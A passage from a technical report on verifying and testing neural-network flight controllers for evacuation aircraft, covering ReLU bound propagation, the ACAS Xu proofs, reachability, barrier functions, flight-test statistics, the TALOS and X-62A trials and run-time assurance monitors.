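where c runs over the conditions. Suppose a controller fails on 0.1 per cent of missions with satellite navigation and on 5 per cent of missions with jamming. If the enemy jams one mission in a hundred, the overall failure rate is 0.15 per cent. If the aircraft moves to a sector where the enemy jams 40 per cent of missions, the rate rises to 2.1 per cent, fourteen times as high, with the same controller and the same simulator. A commander who has the two separate rates can redo this sum for each sector, which a single overall figure would not allow.

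## Proving properties of a neural network controller

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For a network N, the usual claim is

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y

X might contain every combination of a height between 0 and 30 metres and a descent speed between 0 and 5 metres per second, and Y might contain every command that keeps the acceleration below 2 g. The proof covers every point in X, including those the aircraft rarely meets. Developers therefore don't need to know how often a condition occurs, which they mostly have to guess for evacuation under fire. However, they must be able to write the condition as a set of inputs.

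A verification tool can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X that breaks the property) or no conclusion. An inconclusive result is not evidence for or against the controller.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Most networks that engineers have verified consist of *ReLU* (rectified linear) units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

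Take an invented network that sets an aircraft's vertical speed during landing. Its inputs are the camera's confidence x₁ and the lidar's confidence x₂ that something is in the way, each between 0 and 1. It has three ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − 1, in metres per second, with negative values for descent. The aircraft must never descend faster than 1.5 metres per second, so y must be at least −1.5 for all inputs.

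*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h₃.
- y is at least 0 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and at most 2 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1.

These bounds are correct but inconclusive, because the lower bound of −3 is below the limit of −1.5. In fact, the output never falls below −1. The unit h₂ is positive only when the camera's confidence is higher than the lidar's, and h₃ only when the lidar's is higher, so they can't both equal 1. Interval propagation tracks the range of each unit but not how the units depend on each other. In a deep network, each layer's ranges are computed from the loose ranges of the layer before, so the error usually grows.

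*Linear bound propagation* keeps some of the connection by using straight lines instead of fixed limits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. This gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₃ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two cancels the inputs and gives h₂ + h₃ ≤ 1. The lower bound on y rises from −3 to −2, which is still too low.

*Branching* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₃ is zero and y = 2x₂ − 1. Otherwise h₂ is zero and y = 2x₁ − 1. In both cases y is at least −1, which completes the proof. A tool could also split the input region into smaller boxes, and here seven boxes would be enough for plain interval propagation. That works well with few inputs, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million boxes.

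The proof establishes only the limit on descent speed. If the camera detects a person below with full confidence (x₁ = 1) and dust prevents the lidar from detecting anything (x₂ = 0), the network still commands a descent at 1 metre per second. Checking a second requirement, that the aircraft must not descend when either confidence exceeds one half, would expose this fault by producing the case as a counterexample, but only if someone had thought to specify that requirement.

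### Constraint solving and the ACAS X networks

Exact methods prove a property by showing that no violation exists. Engineers write the network, the set X and the violation as equations and inequalities, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies them all. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a network consists of linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle well, apart from its activation functions (here ReLU). Each ReLU is either active, passing its sum on, or inactive, giving zero. Once the solver fixes the state of every unit, only a linear problem remains. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is 8 for the landing network and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units.

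*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that avoids most of these combinations. It starts from a trial solution in which some units may break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one by one. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm split a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10 per cent of the units often narrowed the ranges enough to determine the states of all the others. The paper also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time remains exponential, as far as anyone knows.

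The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, with neural networks replacing its large table. The prototype had 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, one for every combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

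One property says that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input x with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, and ψ ≥ 3.10 radians
v_own ≥ 980 and v_other ≥ 960 feet per second

the scores s must satisfy

s_clear(x) > min(s_weak left(x), s_weak right(x), s_strong left(x), s_strong right(x))

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the team tested, using just under eight hours of computing and 52,080 case splits.

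Other properties took longer to prove or failed. A limit on the "clear of conflict" score for distant, slow traffic took 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that covered almost every position and speed. For one network, it found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the requirement. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory.

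The head-on property covers a very small part of the problem. The aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The proof rules out a badly wrong advisory at that moment, but a turn would probably come too late to help. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

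Larger sets of inputs take much longer to check. The team also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. For one of the inputs tested, it took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

### What current tools can prove

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which verification tools attempt the same problems on computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set took no more than six hours. The problems come from the same ten properties that Reluplex attempted, including the two on which it ran out of time. Part of the improvement comes from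 hardware, because the best tools run linear bound propagation with branching on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

Image networks remain much harder to verify. In one set of 60 problems, the best tool solved 38. The classifiers had been trained in a way meant to make them easier to verify, but the organisers deliberately included many hard cases. The properties being verified are also very narrow. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the classifier has to recognise an object while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is far less than the camera on a hovering helicopter moves.

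Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is hard to notice unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such a check would also help with Vibecheck, the runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck has no incorrect results on record, but a certification authority would want stronger evidence than its competition score.

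Rounding is a further difficulty because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas a flight computer rounds every number. Ladner and colleagues specified one version of the software that runs the networks so that everyone would get the same result, but they acknowledge that a borderline case could give a different result on another system. Aircraft developers would have to prove the property with some margin or use a tool that accounts for rounding.

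### Following the aircraft and the network together

All the properties so far concern a single decision. *Closed-loop reachability* analyses the network and the aircraft together over a series of decisions. The tool starts with a set of states, such as every height between 9 and 11 metres and every descent speed between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. It bounds the commands that the network could give for any state in that set, then uses a model of the dynamics to bound where those commands could take the aircraft before the next decision. It encloses the result in a simple shape and repeats these steps from there. If no shape touches an unsafe state, every flight in the model that starts in the set stays safe for the period analysed.

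The enclosing shapes are slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If each step makes the set an extra 5 per cent wider, it is more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten decisions per second. The problem is worse when a tool loses the connection between state and command. A sensible controller climbs when the aircraft is too low and descends when it is too high. A tool that stores heights and commands as separate ranges must also allow for an aircraft that is too high and still climbing, so the computed set can grow even when every real flight settles down. Better tools use shapes that preserve some of the connection.

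Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 benchmarks. These are some of the results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich:

| System | Requirement | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | settle at the target height within 5 seconds | proved | 33 s |
| Aeroplane | stay within limits on attitude and sideways position for 2 seconds | counterexample | 7 s |
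| Docking spacecraft | stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds | inconclusive | 95 s |
| Mobile robot, standard training | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 seconds | proved | 412 s |
| Mobile robot, robust training | the same | proved | 2 s |

The quadrotor result is the most relevant to evacuation. Its model has 12 state variables, and a network with three layers of 64 units updates the command ten times a second. But every flight starts level and without rotation, within 0.4 metres of a reference point, and the equations contain no wind. On the spacecraft, simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew too large to be useful. The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but training one of them on sets of possible states instead of single states made its proof about 180 times faster. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it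 before they train the controller.

The competition also includes a closed-loop version of ACAS X that advises pilots to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending toward another about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to each advisory with a range of accelerations. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed far enough apart in both cases.

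Descents of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second failed with both pilots, but no network could have prevented these failures. The strongest response in the benchmark is an acceleration of a third of g, which takes about 30 feet to stop a descent of 25.5 feet per second, and the aircraft may start only 29 feet above the limit. Engineers who receive a counterexample should first check whether any controller could have met the requirement from that state. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the violations occur, so these are not near collisions.

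### Safety certificates

A reachability proof covers a few seconds, while a *barrier function* can show that the aircraft stays safe for as long as the model holds. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x. If f(x, u) is the state that follows when the controller gives command u in state x, the function must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state in which the aircraft may start.
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
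- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, N(x))) ≥ 0.

The aircraft starts with B at or above zero, and the third condition keeps B there at every step. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, the aircraft can never reach one. When engineers model time as continuous, they often replace the third condition with dB/dt ≥ −αB(x), where α is a positive constant. B may then fall while it is positive, but not once it reaches zero.

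Suppose an aircraft must not go below a height of 3 metres while people may be underneath. Let z be its height above that floor, v its descent speed and a the strongest upward acceleration it can produce. A suitable barrier function is

B = z − v²/(2a)

which is the distance to the floor minus the distance the aircraft needs to stop. With a at 2 metres per second squared, a descent of 4 metres per second takes 4 metres to stop. At 5 metres above the floor B is 1, and at 3 metres it is −1, which means that the aircraft can no longer stop in time. Under full braking, z and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A controller that brakes fully whenever B reaches zero therefore satisfies the third condition.

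For a more complicated system, developers can train a second network to serve as B and use a verification tool to check the conditions. Ladner and colleagues include 12 problems of this type, for systems with two to six state variables. The tools had to check whether the certificate excludes unsafe states and whether the system never leaves the safe set, throughout a bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. An evacuation aircraft with a swinging patient has many more than six state variables.

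### Proofs and an evacuation landing

Any proof that involves motion depends on its model of the dynamics. Suppose a hit on the rotor halves the upward acceleration in the last example to 1 metre per second squared. At 4 metres above the floor and descending at 4 metres per second, the controller calculates that B is zero and brakes fully. The aircraft now needs 8 metres to stop, so it crosses the floor at 2.8 metres per second. The proof remains valid only for the undamaged aircraft.

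Developers can instead prove the property for a range of accelerations, say from 1 to 2 metres per second squared. The controller must then start braking twice as far from the floor as it would if the acceleration were always 2, which slows every landing. Developers can also add the measured gap between simulator and aircraft as a disturbance, as Akella and colleagues did with their robots. Both methods cover only changes that developers have bounded in advance. A bent rotor blade can make the aircraft roll when the controller commands a climb, and a model that contains only height and descent speed cannot represent that roll. Current benchmarks are far from such conditions. The model of one vehicle in the tests by Sasaki and colleagues includes a disturbance, but of at most 0.0001. A stability benchmark in VNN-COMP replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network that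 approximates them, so a proof there applies to the approximation.

The rule "do not descend onto people" is harder still, because nobody can define the set of camera images it applies to. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 numbers, and no known list of inequalities on these numbers separates images that show a person under the aircraft from all others. The person may be standing, crawling, lying under a blanket or half hidden by dust. Engineers can define the set of all images that differ from one photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel, but a proof for that set covers only one person in one position, in nearly unchanged light.

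One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, an image generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Its output feeds the controller, and the tool verifies the two networks as one network with only four inputs. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs. If the generator cannot produce an image of a soldier under a blanket, the proof does not cover that case. Only tests can show whether the generated images match those of a real camera.

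Despite these limits, proofs are useful for parts of the aircraft with few inputs. Suppose a detector reports the distance to the nearest person, and a small network chooses the vertical speed from that distance, the height, the descent speed, the wind and the load. Developers can try to prove that the network never commands a descent when the reported distance is below 10 metres. With five inputs, the problem is close in size to the ACAS Xu problems, which the best tools solve in under two minutes each. The proof would rule out accidents caused by the network commanding a descent when the detector has reported a person within 10 metres, including in combinations of wind and load that no simulation had covered. If the detector misses one person in a thousand, however, the aircraft will still descend towards that person, so developers also have to measure the miss rate by testing.

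Another good candidate for proof is a simple backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects that the learned one is close to a limit. The backup only has to level the aircraft, stop the descent or climb away, so its model and requirements can be small. The proof must cover every state in which the backup might take over, including steep banks and fast descents. It must also cover a damaged aircraft, since damage is one of the most likely reasons the backup would be needed.

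## What flight tests and field service can establish

A real flight tests the controller, sensors and airframe together in real weather, including effects that simulators and proofs leave out. But developers can fly only hundreds or thousands of real missions, compared with millions in a simulator. The number of missions flown without a failure limits how low a failure rate they can establish, and developers can calculate that limit.

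### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails on each flight with probability p, and that flights are independent. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

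p ≈ 3/n

After n flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability per flight is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean flights, the bound is 1 per cent. The true figure may be much lower, but a controller with a 1 per cent chance of crashing on each flight would complete 300 flights without a crash about one time in 20. The officer in StarGate's unit asked for a month of operation. At three flights a day, a month without a failure would give a bound of 3.3 per cent.

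The rule also works for flight hours:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time for ten aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | about 4 months |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 300,000 years |

These figures assume a test with no failures. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

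Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would mean driving until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

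Measuring common failures takes far fewer missions than measuring rare ones. If an evacuation controller wrongly refuses 5 per cent of its missions, about 1,900 missions would yield the 96 wrongful refusals needed to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. A flight programme can therefore measure the rate of wrongful refusals long before it can measure a low crash rate.

### Crewed helicopters as a comparison

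Civil helicopters in the United States have had somewhat fewer than one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in recent years. That rate includes air ambulances, whose own rate varies widely from year to year because it depends on a handful of accidents. At a rate of roughly one per 100,000 hours, a demonstration of equal safety would fall near the middle row of the table.

Flight hours are the usual measure of exposure, but they suit short evacuation flights poorly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that safety-related failures of flight control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense. To achieve a rate of one accident per 100,000 hours, a service with one-hour flights can have one accident per 100,000 flights, but a service with 15-minute flights can have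 only one per 400,000. Accidents per patient delivered would be a fairer comparison.

Military evacuation aircraft must also be compared with different alternatives. A civil air ambulance crew can often wait for better weather or send the patient by road. Near a front line, the enemy may be a greater danger than the controller. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because designers accept more risk from the system's own faults in exchange for more protection from enemy action.

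This can greatly change the evidence needed. The hypothetical casualty from earlier has a 40 per cent chance of dying without evacuation and a 10 per cent chance after a successful flight. Flying is the better choice if the chance of a fatal crash is below one in three. Eight flights under similar conditions without a fatal crash are enough to establish that with 95 per cent confidence.

### Software that must almost never fail

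The target of one failure per billion hours comes from airliners. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a critical system with that failure rate has about a one in ten chance of failing even once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A hundred evacuation aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would log only 300,000 hours in a decade, so a military service might accept a higher rate. At one crash per 100,000 hours, the service should expect about three in that time.

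In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to airline standards. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

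Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to try to calculate a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as developers fix faults. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the six recorded stages of debugging. They fitted a trend line to these results and extended it to the required level. They estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs per second.

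Faster testing helps with some functions. Butler and Finelli calculated that software making one decision a day could reach the same target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A learned function that decides whether to launch an evacuation makes decisions about that often, whereas a flight controller issues ten or more commands a second. But Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually need longer per test and that someone has to know the right answer to each one, which for a launch decision depends on what would have happened to the patient.

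Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. In *Bayesian* statistics, an assessor assigns probabilities to different failure rates before a test, which together form the *prior*, and then updates them with the results. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is one half. An assessor who expects a million hours of safe operation after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have expected them before the test began.

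### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Before flight tests begin, developers usually have simulation results and perhaps a proof that the backup controller works. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of conservative Bayesian inference that takes such evidence into account when assessing self-driving cars.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Most of these probabilities would be guesses, and they can determine the result when a test produces few failures or none. The method of Zhao and colleagues requires only a statement that the assessor can defend, such as being 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below some target. Of all the priors that agree with this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after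 the test.

For a clean record, the worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It places the assessor's confidence θ exactly at the target ε and the remaining doubt just above the limit p that the test is meant to rule out. After n clean hours, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a limit of one crash per 100,000 hours and a target of one per million:

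| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence can replace most of the testing. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no flights at all, so the conclusion depends on whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the proportion of systems verified in the same way that later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that an assessor who knows only that a development method succeeded in all of n earlier projects should put its chance of succeeding again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86 per cent, provided that the new project resembles the old ones. Learned controllers for evacuation aircraft have no such history, though simple backup controllers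 may.

A single crash greatly increases the number of flight hours required. Suppose the assessor was 90 per cent confident beforehand and believes that no aircraft could do better than one crash per 100 million hours. After one crash, the formula requires about 766,000 hours instead of 83,000. The worst prior now assigns the assessor's 90 per cent confidence to a nearly perfect controller, and a crash is strong evidence against having one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that confidence is very sensitive to failures.

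Flights from one airfield in one week of settled weather are not independent tests. If 300 flights consist of 30 groups of ten nearly identical ones, they may provide only as much evidence as about 30 independent flights, which leaves open a failure probability of up to 10 per cent. Salako and Zhao found that when tests are not independent, an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence in the system before testing starts. Below that level, a growing record of success eventually reduces confidence, possibly because a very long run without failures suggests that the tests were too alike.

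### Updates, weather and new sites

The arithmetic assumes that the controller and its conditions stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. If developers retrain a policy after 300 clean flights, the new policy starts with no flights. Engineers can often trace which functions a small change to hand-written code affects, but retraining can alter a network's behaviour for any input.

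Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault could do. In their view, testing can give confidence in a fix only if the new version runs for a long time. Fleet operators will therefore have to choose between correcting faults quickly and keeping one version long enough to learn how safe it is. Grouping corrections into a few large releases would help, but aircraft would fly with known minor faults until the next release.

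Test pilots usually avoid severe weather, which creates a gap that more flights in good weather cannot close. Suppose 300 clean test flights all took place in good weather and one real mission in ten will meet a storm. The tests bound the failure probability at 1 per cent in good weather but say nothing about storms, where it could be anything up to 100 per cent. The overall bound is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

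and even an unlimited number of good-weather flights would only reduce it to 10 per cent. Thirty flights in storms would do more, bringing it down to about 2 per cent.

Old evidence can still be useful after a change of site or season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend the conservative method to a car that has driven through winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor states how confident they are that summer is no more dangerous than winter, which is 90 per cent in the researchers' example, partly because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. With 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence in the safety target is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent. The researchers estimate that the winter evidence replaces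 about 120 summer scenarios, and that beyond a certain point more of it adds almost nothing.

The method is less useful when conditions get harder. An aircraft that has flown safely over flat farmland in summer may move to mountains in winter, or to a sector with heavier jamming, and few assessors could claim to be 90 per cent confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous. The example also assumes that the software does not change. Zhao and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar calculation for new versions, but an assessor would need a good reason to believe that a retrained network is no worse than the old one.

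### A helicopter that chose its own landing sites

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2021) describes one of the few published trials that resemble a medical evacuation. TALOS, a system Aurora Flight Sciences built for the US Office of Naval Research to resupply Marines, flew a UH-1 utility helicopter to unprepared sites, chose where to land and landed. Its decision rules were programmed rather than learned, so the trial provides evidence about autonomous landing but not about neural networks. A test pilot was aboard every flight and could take over.

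TALOS scanned each site with lidar from about 200 feet, looked for a clear area with a slope of less than 3 degrees, and planned an escape route. It kept checking the site during the approach and broke off if something got in the way. Costello and colleagues analysed the flights as if they were the two stages of a navy acceptance programme, which first checks a system against its contract and then tests it under realistic conditions.

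The first stage was six scripted flights at Quantico, Virginia, in December 2017 and January 2018. The team used equipment cases as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during approaches. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings with no safety problems, exceeding the researchers' criterion of 25. It had smaller faults, however, because TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable spot, even if a better one was nearby. Its landings also became less consistent in gusts of 19 knots, and changes in the cargo load seemed to make the skids touch down unevenly.

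The second stage took place in April and May 2018 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert. Marines on exercise chose the sites. Over 15 flights, the helicopter made 46 autonomous landings by the researchers' count, though their flight-by-flight figures add up to 47. It had trouble with things that the programmers had not anticipated:

- Desert brush counted as an obstacle. On the first flight, TALOS accepted only two of four sites, though the pilot judged that a crew working closely together could have landed.
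- Marines marked a landing place with sandbags, which is standard practice. TALOS treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot took over.
- Marines needed water at a site with a lot of foliage. TALOS could not find a place to land, and the pilot landed by hand.

The system did better than the team had feared in *brownout*, when dust from the rotor hides the ground. The lidar worked in several near-brownouts, and the helicopter completed one landing in what the pilot considered full brownout.

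Senior naval officers who certify helicopter commanders reviewed the results and agreed unanimously that TALOS was not ready to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues judged it unsuitable for the mission. Although the software had passed every scripted test and none of its decisions would have been unsafe, it failed because it rejected or misjudged landings that a pilot could make. In an evacuation, those errors would have left patients on the ground.

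Costello and colleagues suggest better sensors and a training set of images so that future software can tell a thin bush from a rock. This would probably reduce refusals, but a trained classifier can mistake a rock for a bush, an error that TALOS's cautious rule mostly avoided.

The trial provides very little evidence about rare emergencies. If all 46 field landings count as independent successes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6.5 per cent on the probability of failure per landing, at 95 per cent confidence. Only one landing took place in full brownout, and a controller that failed 95 per cent of the time in those conditions would still have a one in 20 chance of completing that landing. The published account mentions no engine failure or hostile fire during the landings. Because the pilot was present, the trial also did not show how the software's harder cases would have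 ended without help.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

Learned controllers have flown a full-size aircraft, the X-62A, in a programme run by DARPA and the US Air Force. The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard could switch the controllers off, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights.

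This was a considerable achievement, because the agents had to handle real aerodynamics at high speed and close to another aircraft, but it is thin statistical evidence. DARPA reported 21 test flights. Even 21 flights without a failure, all with one unchanged controller, would not rule out a failure probability of up to 13 per cent per flight. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, so no single version flew all 21.

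Although dogfights are violent, the agents had trained for them and the test team had planned each flight, so the results provide little evidence about unexpected emergencies. They also do not transfer easily to flights carrying patients, because a fighter agent benefits from turning as hard as the aircraft allows.

### Releasing an aircraft in stages

Since no affordable test programme can demonstrate a very low crash rate in advance, developers can limit how many people are exposed while the evidence accumulates. By the Bayesian formula, a system with 1,000 clean hours and no other knowledge about it has a 50 per cent chance of failure over the next 1,000 hours, but only a 1 per cent chance over the next ten. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal for self-driving cars, called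 *confidence bootstrapping*, that formalises this approach. Each stage of deployment covers a limited period, with a conservative calculation bounding the risk, and safe operation during that period then supports a longer one.

Release can begin with *shadow operation*. The learned controller runs aboard a crewed evacuation helicopter and receives the same sensor data as the real system, but its commands go only to a recorder. Engineers compare them with what the crew did. This costs little, puts nobody at additional risk and exposes the software to real dust, radio calls and soldiers. It is best suited to testing perception and launch decisions. It cannot test low-level control properly, because a small error that would have carried the aircraft towards a wall has no effect while a human pilot is flying, and the controller never has to correct for the effects of its own commands.

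When the crew and the controller disagree, engineers have to work out which was right. If a safety pilot takes over and the flight continues safely, that outcome does not show that the takeover was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with safety monitors that brake cars. In both cases, engineers must use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on their simulator.

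The next stage is to carry cargo. The Army's pilotless Black Hawk conversions are already intended for this, and a supply flight to a forward position uses many of the same functions as an evacuation. If 3,000 cargo flights pass without a crash, the bound on the crash rate falls to 0.1 per cent per flight without any risk to a patient. But cargo can wait for better weather, has no injuries that the flight could aggravate, and stays still if it is properly secured. Cargo flights therefore provide good evidence about navigation and landing, less about loading, and almost none about what a patient can tolerate. Developers can fill part of that gap by recording acceleration on every cargo flight and comparing it with the limits for a patient.

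When the aircraft starts to carry patients, operators can keep to a narrow operational design domain, such as surveyed landing sites in daylight and light wind, and widen it as the record grows. Each extension needs its own flights. A thousand daytime landings are only partial evidence for landings at night, and separate permissions for night flying and strong wind do not cover strong wind at night. Commanders will sometimes want to go beyond the domain for a patient with no other chance. The calculation for the invented casualty suggests that they may be right to do so, but operators should record the flight and its conditions as an exception, so that a lucky success does not lead to routine permission.

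Evidence from flight tests and field service depends on good incident reports. Salako and Muhammad show that records which note failures without their types can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For an evacuation aircraft, refusing a safe landing and descending towards a person are both failures, but a single total doesn't distinguish them. A useful record would also include the software version, the weather, near misses, and every refusal or human takeover. Zhao and colleagues caution against basing safety claims on a falling number of takeovers, which can fall because the aircraft has become safer, because it flies easier routes, or because its supervisors have stopped watching closely.

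In war, investigators may be unable to tell whether enemy fire or the controller caused a loss, a problem that civil reporting systems rarely face. Suppose three aircraft disappear over contested ground in 200 evacuation flights. If enemy fire brought down all three, the other 197 flights, all without a controller failure, put an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the controller's failure probability. If the controller caused all three losses, the bound is about 3.9 per cent. Investigators cannot tell which bound applies unless the aircraft transmitted data during the flight or someone recovers a recorder. An operator who attributes every such loss to enemy action will never discover a fault that appears only under fire.

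## Monitors and backup controllers in flight

Flight tests cannot rule out rare failures of a learned controller, but developers can limit the harm those failures do. *Run-time assurance* adds a monitor that checks the learned controller throughout the flight and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup when the aircraft nears a safety limit. Most of the safety argument then concerns the monitor and the backup, which engineers can analyse far more thoroughly than a large neural network.

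### How the parts fit together

Control engineers proposed this arrangement in 1998 as the *Simplex architecture*. A 2001 article on aerospace uses described it as "using simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*. F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance, and its second edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan and colleagues took part in drafting that edition. In the design they describe, four things happen in each cycle:

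1. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency and passes on only what the trusted parts can rely on.
2. The learned controller calculates a command.
3. The monitor compares the aircraft's state, and in some designs the command itself, with preset limits.
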